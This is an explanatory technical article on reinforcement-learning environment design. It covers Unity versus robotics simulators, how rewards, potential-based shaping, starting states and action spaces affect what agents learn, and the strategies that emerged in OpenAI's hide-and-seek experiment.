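Google DeepMind's earlier platform, DeepMind Lab, ran on the engine of the shooting game Quake III, which allowed only first-person views and primitive physics. In *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence*, Ward, Bolt and colleagues (2020) describe how the company adopted Unity to build a wider range of environments. They separate three things that the rolling-ball script mixes together. The scene holds the objects, an "Avatar" defines what an agent can sense and do, and a "Task" defines the reward, how episodes start and end, and how time advances. Designers can then reuse a scene with a new task, or give two agents in the same simulation different tasks.

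A game usually lengthens its time steps when a scene becomes too complex, so that the action keeps pace with the clock. In training, this would make the simulation's behavior depend on how busy the computer was. DeepMind therefore controlled the time between frames, with a default of 33 milliseconds. Designers can still vary the time between an agent's decisions. In a construction task, for example, after the agent places a block, the simulation runs until everything has come to rest, and then the agent receives its next observation.

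DeepMind packages each environment with all the software it depends on in a container, a bundle that runs the same way on different computers. Any learning program can connect to it through a published protocol. ML-Agents, by contrast, is designed to turn an existing Unity project into an environment and to put trained agents back into the game. Ward and colleagues say their own system, DeepMind's, may not suit these uses.

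A speed test used a game of collecting apples and avoiding lemons, in which the agent received a small image at every step. With a graphics card, one copy of the game produced 1,060 frames per second, and 16 copies together produced 9,982. Each frame covers 33 milliseconds of play, so the 16 copies generated about five and a half minutes of play per second of computing. Without the card, 16 copies produced 6,788 frames per second.

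To show that these environments are versatile, Ward and colleagues list published studies that used them. The studies include the construction task, eight exploration problems in which an agent has to reach a large apple, a world of movable blocks, and eight memory tests. DeepMind also built XLand, a large family of generated games, in Unity. The list shows the range of tasks that can be built in Unity, but the studies don't compare its physics with that of other simulators.

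### Unity compared with robotics simulators

| | Unity with ML-Agents | MuJoCo | Isaac Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | PhysX or Havok; plug-ins for Bullet and MuJoCo | its own soft-contact model | PhysX, with Newton in beta |
| Many copies | several per scene, plus several instances of Unity | thousands on a graphics card with MuJoCo Warp | thousands on a graphics card |
| Writing rules | C# scripts that can create, change or remove objects during an episode | models compiled before the run | code that acts on the state of all copies together |

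Much of the difference in **physical accuracy** between Unity and Isaac Lab comes from settings, because both can use the PhysX physics engine. Unity's default step of 0.02 seconds is almost five times as long as the substeps in NVIDIA's robot-arm example. A designer can shorten it, but the defaults are tuned for games. A robotics team also has to measure the masses, joints and motors of its machine, whichever simulator it uses. MuJoCo and Isaac Lab are better starting points for a policy that will control a real robot because they are designed for that work.

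Speed depends on the number of copies of the environment. Juliani and colleagues report that Unity environments can run at up to a hundred times real time, depending on the scene and the computer. In one of their tests, a scene with 12 agents balancing balls took about 5 milliseconds per call from Python, or roughly 2,400 agent steps per second. Isaac Lab reached 1.85 million physics steps per second, but on newer hardware and a different task, and the timing excluded the learning program. The two figures therefore can't be compared exactly, though the gap is far too large for those differences to plausibly explain. Isaac Lab's advantage can reverse with a single copy, since one simulated arm ran slower than a real one. Juliani and colleagues also say that Unity needs more memory than simple games do and adds overhead when training spreads across many machines.

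Unity's main strength is that rules are easy to write. A designer can write a rule such as "when the agent presses the button, a pyramid appears, and the gold brick on top is the goal" as an ordinary script, as in one of Unity's example environments. In a simulation that runs on a graphics card, the designer usually has to express such a rule as an operation on tables that cover thousands of worlds, some with a pyramid and some without. Unity is therefore more convenient for studying how objects and rules affect strategies, if the experiment can work with fewer samples.

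### How actively Unity maintains ML-Agents

Unity still maintains the toolkit in 2026, mainly by fixing bugs and keeping it compatible with other software. Unity's changelog shows releases nearly a year apart from November 2022 until version 4.0.0 in August 2025. Three small updates followed, the third, 4.0.3, on 17 April 2026. The *ML Agents* page in the Unity 6.4 manual lists 4.0.3 as the released version for that editor. By August 2026, Unity's package registry also offered version 4.1.0, which fixes several bugs and replaces Gym, an ageing standard interface for learning environments, with its successor, Gymnasium.

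New research features are rarer. Unity last added a learning algorithm in March 2021, for agents that work in groups, and in November 2022 it began letting users add their own. No release since then has moved the physics onto a graphics card. Unity's forum is also fairly quiet. A thread about whether ML-Agents was still good for a thesis had two replies in January 2026. ML-Agents is probably still good for a thesis that needs a few dozen copies of a scene and unusual rules.

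## What does the designer fix, and what is left to training?

Before training starts, the designer of a Unity scene sets the objects, the forces, the reward and the end conditions. The actions and the physics determine what the agent can do. Given these, the reward and the discount factor determine the expected return of each possible policy, and the policies with the highest expected return are called optimal. The learning algorithm then searches among the possible policies and ends with one that may not be optimal.

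### Why the environment fixes the best policies

The five quantities S, A, P, R and γ determine the optimal policies through one equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q*(s, a) = expected value of [R + γ × (highest Q* available in the next state)]

Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. For the rolling ball, the value of a push to the left is the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the best next push. Each pair of state and action has one such equation and one unknown, its Q* value. If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the equations have exactly one solution. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q* in every state. When actions tie, it can take any of them, so there can be many optimal policies.

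The learning algorithm doesn't appear in the equation, and neither does luck. They affect only which policy training finds.

### A goal, a loop and a time limit

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. In one direction, a goal ten steps away pays 1 and ends the episode. In the other, a four-step loop leads back to the fork and pays 0.05 each time round. The discount factor is 0.99, and a reward that arrives after n steps counts for 0.99ⁿ of its size. (The earlier formula for G doesn't discount the first step, which would make every plan about 1% more valuable and leave their order unchanged.)

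going straight = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

looping forever = 0.05 × (0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + …) = 0.05 × 0.99⁴ / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 1.22

The best plan never reaches the goal, although the goal pays twenty times as much as a loop. Small changes to the rules give different answers:

| Loop bonus | Time limit | Best plan | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 each time | none | loop forever | 1.22 |
| 0.05 each time | 40 steps | seven loops, then the goal | 0.98 |
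| 0.05, first time only | none or 40 steps | one loop, then the goal | 0.92 |
| 0.03 each time | none or 40 steps | straight to the goal | 0.90 |

Without a time limit, the best plan switches from reaching the goal to repeating the loop when the bonus exceeds about 0.037. A designer who chooses a bonus of 0.05 instead of 0.03 therefore sets a different task, even though both values might seem negligible.

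With a limit of 40 steps, the best plan is to make seven loops and then walk to the goal, which takes 38 steps. An eighth loop would leave too little time to reach the goal, and looping until time runs out earns only 0.40. Every four steps added to the limit allow one more loop in the best plan. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a one-time milestone bonus prevents repeated collection but can still change which route is preferable, and the row where the bonus is given only once supports this.

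The seven-loop plan also requires the time remaining to be part of the state, because the agent has to turn towards the loop at step 0 and towards the goal at step 28 from the same spot. If the designer leaves the time out of the observations and the policy has no memory, a policy that always makes the same choice at the fork does better going straight to the goal, for 0.90, than looping every time, for 0.40. The eight numbers that Unity's rolling ball observes don't include the time either.

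### Fixed, but not known

The fork has 13 places to stand, so a designer can solve it on paper. A physics world has far more states. Six of the rolling ball's eight observed numbers vary while it is on the platform, and dividing each into 100 values gives a trillion states. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid that observes 38 numbers. Even ten values for each would give 10³⁸ combinations.

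The designer usually has no formula for P either, and can run the physics engine forwards but can't solve it for the best action. P includes the engine's errors, so anyone who works out the best strategy from textbook physics may be solving a slightly different problem from the one the agent faces.

Chess is in the same position. Its rules settle whether White can force a win, and nobody knows the answer.

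A designer can still calculate how much reward a particular plan would earn, as with the ball that might roll off the platform to get back to the middle sooner. One such calculation can prove that another plan beats the intended strategy, but proving that no plan does is much harder, because the designer would have to rule out every alternative, including those nobody has thought of.

Training produces a single policy, with no measure of how far it falls short of the best possible one. If the policy differs from what the designer intended, the reward may favour something else, or training may have stalled before finding the policy that the reward favours. The final policy alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

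### When the other player is part of the environment

Competition takes part of P out of the designer's hands. Suppose a hider picks one of two hiding places and a seeker has time to check only one. The designer can write down what happens for every pair of actions, a for the hider and b for the seeker. But the hider faces a transition rule that also depends on how often the seeker chooses each b:

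P(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of [the seeker's probability of b in s] × P(s′ | s, a, b)

If the seeker checks the left hiding place 70% of the time, hiding on the right succeeds 70% of the time and hiding on the left 30%, so the hider should go right. Once the seeker learns to check the right, the hider should go left.

No hiding policy is therefore best against every seeker. The usual substitute for an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In this game's equilibrium, each player chooses between the two options at random with equal probability, and the hider succeeds half the time. The designer's rules fix the equilibria just as they fix the optimal policies of a single agent. But a game can have several equilibria with quite different behaviour, and players who keep adapting to each other may circle around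 an equilibrium without settling on it. In a richer world, they may instead keep setting each other new problems, a process called an autocurriculum.

### A bonus that leaves the best policies alone

An agent that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal may never find it by chance, so designers add bonuses to guide learning. This is called reward shaping, and it can accidentally create loops. In an early case, an agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in a lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

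Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of bonus avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever potential the designer chooses, the optimal policies stay the same.

The designer might want to encourage the agent at the fork to visit the first spot on the loop. A plain bonus of 0.05 for arriving there makes looping forever the best plan. If the designer instead gives that spot a potential of 0.05 and every other spot 0, stepping onto it earns 0.99 × 0.05 − 0 = 0.0495. Stepping off it earns 0.99 × 0 − 0.05 = −0.05, which counts for −0.0495 because it comes one step later. The two cancel, so the loop earns nothing and going straight is best again.

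The same cancellation works on any path. With each bonus discounted as in the formula for G, the total is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each state's potential enters with a plus sign when the agent arrives and with a minus sign and the same discount when it leaves. After T steps only the two ends remain:

total bonus = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends in a state with zero potential, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀). If it never ends, γᵀ goes to zero and the total is again −Φ(s₀), as long as the potentials are bounded. Every plan from the same start therefore gets the same total bonus. Klassen adds that the same is true for any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

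*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) shows that loops can still earn a bonus under this scheme, contrary to a common claim. If the potential at the fork is −1, each loop earns about 0.04 in bonuses, and looping forever earns 1 in total. But going to the goal also earns 1 in bonuses, plus the reward for the goal.

The potential has to be zero wherever the episode ends, which is important when the time limit is short. If a 40-step limit ends the episode in a state with potential Φ, the agent keeps 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, of Φ. The agent could then get more reward by being in a high-potential state when time runs out, unless the designer sets the potential to zero there as well.

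Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than adding a potential-based bonus or rescaling the whole reward may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The plain bonus of 0.03 did no harm at the fork, but a designer would have to calculate the alternatives to know that. A potential-based bonus needs no such calculation, so a designer can leave the set of optimal policies unchanged without knowing which policies are optimal.

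Bahrpeyma reports that, with several agents, potential-based bonuses likewise leave the Nash equilibria unchanged. If there is more than one equilibrium, this result doesn't determine which one training will reach.

### The same best policy, different results from training

The theorem concerns the best policies and does not guarantee that training will find one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. The ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state, which is the highest return obtainable from it. The agent would then only have to compare the immediate rewards of its actions, but a designer who already knew those values would have little need to train it.

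Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested the difference in small grid worlds. An agent that saw only its immediate surroundings had to find the one gap in a wall or a line of lava, then reach the goal. They kept the PPO settings the same and changed only the bonus. In 20 runs, the agent got a bonus for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal, with no deduction for moving away, and it never learned the task. Stepping back and forth between two squares forever would have given it about 2.0 in bonuses, roughly as much as the most it could get by reaching the goal.

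The same distance in potential-based form worked well with the wall, where the agents ended with a 97% success rate. With the lava, they ended with 61%, compared with 76% without any bonus, though the two conditions did not differ reliably over training as a whole. A potential based on the shortest path around the lava raised the success rate to 93%. In theory, these potentials do not change the best policy, apart from a small remainder at the time limit.

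A bonus that leaves the best strategy unchanged can still mislead an agent at first. Both potentials were negative everywhere except where the episode ended, and stepping into the lava ended it. Halfway to the goal, that step therefore earned an immediate bonus of about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earned 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying in the lava earns no more in bonuses than reaching the goal, so lava is never the best choice. But early in training, 53% of episodes with this potential ended in lava, compared with 23% without a bonus.

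Some failures have no explanation yet. With a smaller field of view and a wall instead of lava, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential failed to learn, while all 10 runs without a bonus learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small bonus the agent received even for standing still. When they reversed its sign, 2 of 10 runs still failed.

Jeon and colleagues found a similar difference in a physics simulation. They trained their humanoid to run at commanded speeds, ten times with a basic reward and ten times with added potential-based bonuses for posture. With the basic reward alone, the humanoid tended to run with its legs turned inwards. The team thinks this stance most likely prevented falls early in training and then persisted, although it seemed to hurt fast turns later. With the bonuses, the legs stayed straight and the humanoid earned slightly more of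 the basic reward. The inward stance was therefore probably left over from early training, not the best way to earn the basic reward. However, the bonuses may also have slightly changed the best policy. The team left the discount factor out of them to keep training stable, which adds a small direct reward for good posture, equal to 1% of the potential at each step.

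## Which design choices change what a single agent learns?

The environment fixes which policies are best, but training can end with a different one. Researchers therefore have to change a design choice, train again and compare the results to learn its effect. Reda, Tao and van de Panne did this for simulated walking in *Learning to Locomote* (2020). Their characters came from PyBullet, a package built on the Bullet physics engine, and included the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2D, the four-legged Ant, the two-dimensional runner HalfCheetah and a humanoid. The researchers used TD3, a training algorithm that estimates the return of each action from stored experience and shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. They ran each experiment with the same ten random seeds (numbers that fix the chance events in a run) and averaged the results.

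Most of these results are total rewards. A higher reward can mean that the agent changed its strategy and moves in a different way, but it can also mean that the agent learned the same walk sooner or walks better with the same strategy.

### Starting states

By default, PyBullet starts each episode with every joint angle within 0.1 of zero. The team widened this range in stages, up to each joint's full range of movement, and tested policies on these wider ranges.

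| Character | Range of starts in the test | Reward if trained on those starts | Reward if trained on narrow starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | narrow (default) | 2,459 | 2,459 |
| Walker2D | 30% of full range | 2,359 | 644 |
| Walker2D | 50% | 1,793 | 199 |
| Walker2D | full | 585 | 10 |
| Ant | full | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| HalfCheetah | full | 2,002 | 2,118 |

The Walker2D policy trained on a narrow range of starts is nearly useless on the broadest ones. Training on 30% of the full range reduces performance only slightly, since that policy scores almost as high on its varied starts as the default policy does on its easy ones.

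The scores of 2,459 and 585 come from different tests, so they don't show that varied training makes an agent walk worse from the standard pose. Many starting states in the broadest range may be hard to recover from. In general, widening the range slowed learning and lowered the final reward, but produced policies that coped with more situations.

HalfCheetah is the exception, as training from a narrow range of starting positions worked slightly better than training from a broad range, even when the agent was tested on the broad range. Reda and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah and Ant are so stable after falling to the ground that different starts soon lead to similar states. This explanation fits HalfCheetah better than Ant, which lost about half its reward on unfamiliar starts.

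### Choices that mainly change speed and score

Some changes to the observations affected only how fast the agent learned. The humanoid learned faster when the team added the positions of its joints in space, which could in principle be calculated from the joint angles, but it ended with the same reward. A signal marking the phase of each stride sped up Hopper's learning but had no effect on HalfCheetah's. Removing the signals for ground contact lowered Ant's final reward but not that of Hopper, Walker2D or HalfCheetah.

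Control frequency had a larger effect. Hopper and Walker2D did best at the default of 60 decisions per second, Ant at 30, and the humanoid at 15 or 20. HalfCheetah was not very sensitive to the frequency. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of slower reactions, because the program updated the policy and applied the discount factor once per decision. Fewer decisions therefore also meant fewer updates for the same amount of simulated time.

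The way an episode ends also matters. TD3 learns by comparing its estimate for an action with a target:

target = reward + γ × estimated return from the next state

When a character falls, the program drops the second term, because no more reward will follow. If it also drops the term when the 1,000-step time limit runs out, the algorithm wrongly learns to expect no more reward from a character that is still running well. Keeping the term at time-outs corrected this error and raised the reward, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more often. The time limit here is only a convenience for training, whereas in the example of the fork and the loop it was part of the task and changed the best plan.

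### Choices that change the behaviour

PyBullet gives its walkers a survival bonus at every timestep until they fall. Reda and colleagues trained Walker2D with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then tested every policy without the bonus. The default of 1 worked best. With no bonus, the walker tended to fall forwards, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced without ever taking a step.

A rough calculation explains the standing. Suppose walking earns 1.5 more per step than standing, and a beginner falls on 1% of its steps, while a standing character never falls. With a discount factor of 0.99:

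expected return = reward per step / (1 − 0.99 × chance of staying up)

| Survival bonus | Standing still | Clumsy walking | Walking without falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 126 | 250 |
| 5 | 500 | 327 | 650 |

With a bonus of 5, walking yields more reward than standing only if the character falls less than about once in 330 steps. Early in training it falls more often than that, so training favours standing, even though a skilled walker would get more reward. On these assumptions, the large bonus doesn't change the best strategy but makes it much harder to learn.

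The action space can lead to the same trap. Instead of choosing the torque at a joint directly, a policy can choose a target angle and leave the torque to a simple controller that works like a damped spring:

torque = −k_p × (angle − target angle) − k_d × angular speed

The designer sets the two constants, k_p and k_d. A fixed set of target angles holds a pose, so the agent easily learns to stand still and collect the survival bonus. Target angles often sped up early learning but sometimes led to a lower final reward. To get Walker2D to do more than stand, the team first trained it on broader starting states for 180,000 steps, so its comparison reflects both the target angles and this initial training.

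For motor strength, Reda and colleagues rely on 2019 work by Farzad Abdolhosseini, who multiplied the default torque limits by values between 0.6 and 1.6 and trained with PPO. Characters with stronger motors earned more reward, and below a certain strength they failed to walk. But strong motors also tend to produce unnatural movement, so Reda and colleagues suggest starting with high limits and lowering them during training.

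The rule for ending an episode after a fall can change which strategy an agent learns. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) rewarded simulated creatures for forward speed, with a tiny penalty for effort, and ended the episode when the head dropped below half its original height. Without this rule, almost all the creatures immediately fell over and moved like snakes. The end condition kept them on their feet, since the reward had no term for posture. Gupta and colleagues mention this only briefly and give no figures, but the difference they describe is clearly one of strategy rather than learning speed.

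Reda and colleagues caution that they used one algorithm on fairly simple characters, and that other algorithms may respond differently.

### What the terrain teaches

The two-legged walker that learned to jump and crouch on the obstacle courses of Heess and colleagues had a reward with several terms for posture:

r = 10v − |h − 1.2| + 0.5n − 10 × [h < 0.3] − 0.1‖u‖²

Here v is forward speed, h the height of the torso above the feet, n a measure of how upright the torso is, and u the motor effort. The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The second term penalizes crouching slightly. Lowering the torso half a metre from its preferred height subtracts 0.5 per step, while moving forward at one metre per second adds 10. The walker learned to crouch under platforms despite this penalty because crouching let it keep moving. The large penalty for a very low torso helps explain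 why it didn't crawl everywhere. The designers partly specified the upright walk but left the jumps and crouches to training.

A four-legged body learned to turn left and right around walls, although it earned reward only for moving forwards. On one course, it learned to distinguish obstacles it had to climb from those it had to walk around. These skills varied little between random seeds.

A walker learned faster on tracks where the hurdles gradually grew taller than on tracks that mixed high and low ones, since an untrained walker has almost no chance of clearing a tall hurdle by luck. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Liu and David, 2026) reports a similar effect in a small grid world, where environments that were each insufficient alone trained an agent well when combined. Heess and colleagues also tested walkers on unfamiliar friction,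 slopes, rubble and motor strengths. In some of these tests, walkers trained on hurdles did better than those trained on flat ground. Developers randomise simulations for real robots because varied training can also prepare them for unfamiliar conditions.

The humanoid was much less predictable. With the same terrain and settings, different seeds produced clearly different gaits. Some were worse, probably because they got stuck during training, but others earned about the same reward. The humanoid can move in 28 independent ways, compared with nine for the walker, so many more gaits can earn the same reward. The terrain required it to cross a gap, but chance strongly influenced how it did so.

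### When the body changes too

Wang, Chen and colleagues note in *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025) that designers usually keep the body fixed and train only the policy. Gupta and colleagues varied the body too. They started each run with 576 random bodies made of a head and jointed limbs, and trained a policy for each one. A program then repeatedly picked four bodies, copied the best of them with a small random change, and trained the copy from scratch. Each run tried about 4,000 bodies.

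The researchers evolved creatures three times in each of three environments. On flat ground, the creatures moved like lizards or kept falling forwards and catching themselves on a single front limb. On hills, steps and rubble, many had two symmetrical front limbs instead of one, which made them steadier. When the creatures also had to push a box to a target, they evolved arms that reached forwards like pincers.

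To test whether the bodies had improved, the team took the ten best from each environment and trained new policies for them on eight other tasks. Bodies from the box-pushing environment beat those from flat ground on seven of the eight, and the advantage grew when the team cut training to a fifth. The environment had therefore affected how easily later agents could learn, even though they inherited only a body. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of terrain, though, because the box-pushing environment also had a different goal and reward.

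### Is human shaping the main bottleneck?

Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) argue in *Position* that the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning for many robot tasks is the work of environment shaping, which means changing the observations, actions, rewards, starting states and end conditions so that an agent can learn. They observe that robotics teams often leave PPO at its default settings and adjust the environment until training works.

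Their main evidence comes from three tasks that NVIDIA supplied with Isaac Gym. The team removed one piece of shaping at a time, retrained the policy, and tested every policy in an environment with no shaping.

| What they removed | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged ANYmal |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| detailed reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| shaped actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
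| selected observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| early end of failed episodes | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| varied starting states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| varied goals | 141,155 | – | −2,516 |

Most of the choices are essential for at least one robot, but few matter equally for all three. Park and colleagues write that ending failed episodes early helps on every task, yet ANYmal scored slightly better without it. The hand scored more than three times as high when trained on a single goal. The comparison gives only one score per condition and doesn't show how much repeated runs vary, so small differences mean little.

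The choices also interact. The team searched for good environments by improving one element at a time until no single change helped. In all three tasks, this search could stop at a poor combination that could be improved only by changing two or more elements at once. They then tested Eureka, in which a language model writes reward functions and revises them after seeing the training results. With GPT-4, Eureka matched human designers on ANYmal when it designed only the reward, only the observations or only the actions, scoring between 0.97 and 0.99. Its score fell to 0.20 when it designed the reward and observations together, and it produced no working code when it had to design all three.

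This is good evidence that shaping determines whether an agent learns the task at all, but weaker evidence that it affects strategy, because a humanoid that scores zero has probably not found another way to run.

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) describes OmniReset, a system that trains a robot arm on different tasks with one reward function, fixed algorithm settings, no demonstrations and no planned sequence of lessons. A program generates four kinds of starting state: the hand away from the object, the hand close to it, the object already in the hand, and the object near its goal. Many episodes therefore begin close to success, and the agent can learn how to connect the stages.

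The strategies differed between tasks, even though the reward formula stayed the same and nobody had specified the sequence of movements. To put a drawer into a cabinet, the arm repeatedly flipped the drawer instead of grasping it firmly, then pushed it in. To attach a table leg, the arm picked the leg up, pressed it against the table to get a better grip, and screwed it into the hole.

OmniReset shows that engineers don't need to design a new reward or curriculum for every task of this kind. But Park and colleagues had called for doing without shaping, which for them includes the choice of starting states, and OmniReset only automates some of that shaping. A person still has to specify the object, its goal positions and the robot's workspace, and the method covers only tasks that move a single rigid object to a target.

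Broad starting states made learning harder for Reda's walkers but made it possible in OmniReset. This is probably because random joint angles mostly put a walker in awkward poses, while OmniReset's starting states are chosen to include ones that a successful attempt would pass through. Yin and colleagues also found that training improved with more parallel copies of the environment.

### Designing observations and rewards together

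Newer work supports the claim that design choices interact. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) had a language model write programs for both the observations and the reward. For each task, their system trained agents on 30 candidates, using the results to guide the next attempt. They then trained new agents on the best candidate with ten new seeds.

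Agents reached success rates of 99%, 99% and 85% on three grid-world tasks. In the two physics tasks, a four-legged robot reached 48% at withstanding pushes, and an arm reached 45% at following a moving point. When the model could rewrite only the reward, success fell to 19% and 1% on the two harder grid tasks. When it could rewrite only the observations, the arm never succeeded.

Joint design worked here, although it had failed with Eureka. The studies used different language models, tasks and search methods, so the reason for the improvement is unclear. Automation also remains unreliable. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that the average candidate reward fails and that finding a good one takes several runs. The designer still has to define success, because the system of Jaswal and colleagues needs that measure to choose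 between candidates.

### Seven action spaces in Unity

*Boosting Reinforcement Learning in 3D Visuospatial Tasks Through Human-Informed Curriculum Design* (Solbach and Tsotsos, 2025) used Unity's ML-Agents to test how the choice of actions affects a visual task. An agent with a camera had to decide whether two objects built from blocks had the same shape, even if one was rotated. It earned 1 for a correct answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. In one of the seven versions, the agent could move freely around the room. In the rest, it chose from a fixed set of viewpoints and pointed the camera at either object.

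The team trained agents with PPO on trials in random order and on two sequences of lessons. One sequence went from apparently easy to hard. The other used human participants' accuracy to decide which rotations to teach first.

| Viewpoints | Random order | Easy to hard | Based on human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94.1% | 95.9% | 96.8% |
| 12 | about 50% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| 24 | about 50% | 92.6% | 93.8% |
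| 48 | about 50% | 0% | 78.6% |
| 72 or 96 | about 50% | 0% | 50% |
| free movement | 0% | not learned | 0% |

A score of 50% is no better than guessing, and agents that could move freely often failed to give any answer. The averages exclude runs that failed because of a bad random start or because the agent suddenly forgot what it had learned, so they overstate how reliably the training works.

These results agree with the earlier findings on walking and robot control that a smaller set of actions can make a task learnable and that the order of training can matter as much as the reward. They extend those findings to a task that depends on vision rather than balance. But changing the viewpoints changes both what the agent can see and what it can do, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of observations and actions.

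The agents also solved the task differently from people. Human participants usually looked at one object and then the other, which requires memory. The agents favoured places where they could see both objects at once, and the best agent with 12 viewpoints chose a single location in 44.5% of its decisions. Solbach and Tsotsos conclude that agents would need some form of memory to use the human strategy. The reward didn't penalize extra looks, so the agents had little reason to look efficiently. With six viewpoints and two objects, only 12 different views were possible, yet agents trained from easy to hard made about 22 observations per trial.

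## Did the designers of OpenAI's hide-and-seek foresee its strategies?

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes how two teams of simulated agents learned to play hide-and-seek at OpenAI. Over hundreds of millions of games, the agents went through six strategies. The first four did not surprise the designers, who thought the fourth would be the last, but then two more appeared. The designers also trained agents under altered rules, so the experiment offers evidence about whether they could control the strategies as well as foresee them.

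### The rules of the game

The game runs in MuJoCo. Each episode has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and walls and rooms in random places. At least three of the boxes are elongated, which makes them good barriers.

Each agent is a sphere with three kinds of action, which it can combine at every step. It can push itself along the two horizontal axes and turn. It can grab the closest object in front of it, which ties the two together until the agent lets go. It can also lock an object in place, and only its own team can then unlock it. The agent observes objects and other agents only if they are in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it. It also has 30 distance sensors and observes how much preparation time is left.

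An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers can't move and nobody earns any reward. After that, the hiders get 1 at every step if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers get the opposite. A team that stays hidden throughout therefore collects 144 points. Agents get −10 if they stray too far outside an 18-metre square, which discourages hiders from simply leaving. (Hiders running away behind boxes were among the exploits the team encountered.)

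The reward has no term for boxes or ramps, but the rules still favour building. Agents earn no reward during the preparation phase, so hiders lose nothing by using it to build a fort, and the seekers can't unlock what the hiders have locked. The designers also chose a high discount factor of 0.998. At the start of an episode, a reward due just after the preparation phase counts for about 83% of its value. With a discount factor of 0.99, as in Unity's tutorial, it would count for 38%.

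The agents shared one policy network, trained with PPO and self-play. Agents with separate networks also reached all six stages but needed more games.

### How opponents set each other new problems

A program supplied each new difficulty on the obstacle courses of Heess and colleagues, but in hide-and-seek much of the difficulty comes from the other team. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) calls this an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that learners generate by adapting to one another.

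Their example is a one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who places white stones, turns this into real Go, which is complex enough to study for a lifetime.

When one side changes its strategy, the other side's best response changes too, as in the game with two hiding places. In a physical game, the other side must also learn the movements needed to carry out that response. Both sides explore new behaviour just by pursuing reward, because the opponent keeps changing what earns it.

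This process doesn't guarantee progress. In rock-paper-scissors, the same challenges keep recurring. Agents that forget how to beat old strategies can get stuck in a similar cycle, so successful self-play systems usually train against many older opponents as well as the latest one. Leibo and colleagues also distinguish between challenges from outside a group, such as a rival team, and challenges from within it, such as members who leave the work to others. Hide-and-seek mainly produces the first kind, because teammates share their reward.

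### The six strategies

| Stage | Who changes | Strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | both teams | hiders flee and seekers chase | early in training |
| 2. Fort building | hiders | move boxes together or against walls and lock them | about 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | seekers | drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | about 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | hiders | take the ramps to the edge of the field and lock them | about 110 million |
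| 5. Box surfing | seekers | ride a box to the fort and jump in | about 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | hiders | lock every ramp and box before building | about 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which is based partly on interviews with the team. The others come from Baker and colleagues, who plotted the progression over three independent training runs.

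The strategies built on one another instead of repeating in a cycle. Hiders in the sixth stage still built forts and locked the ramps, since dropping either defence would have let an old attack work again. Every added defence took time, and the preparation phase was short. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often couldn't lock them all in time. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

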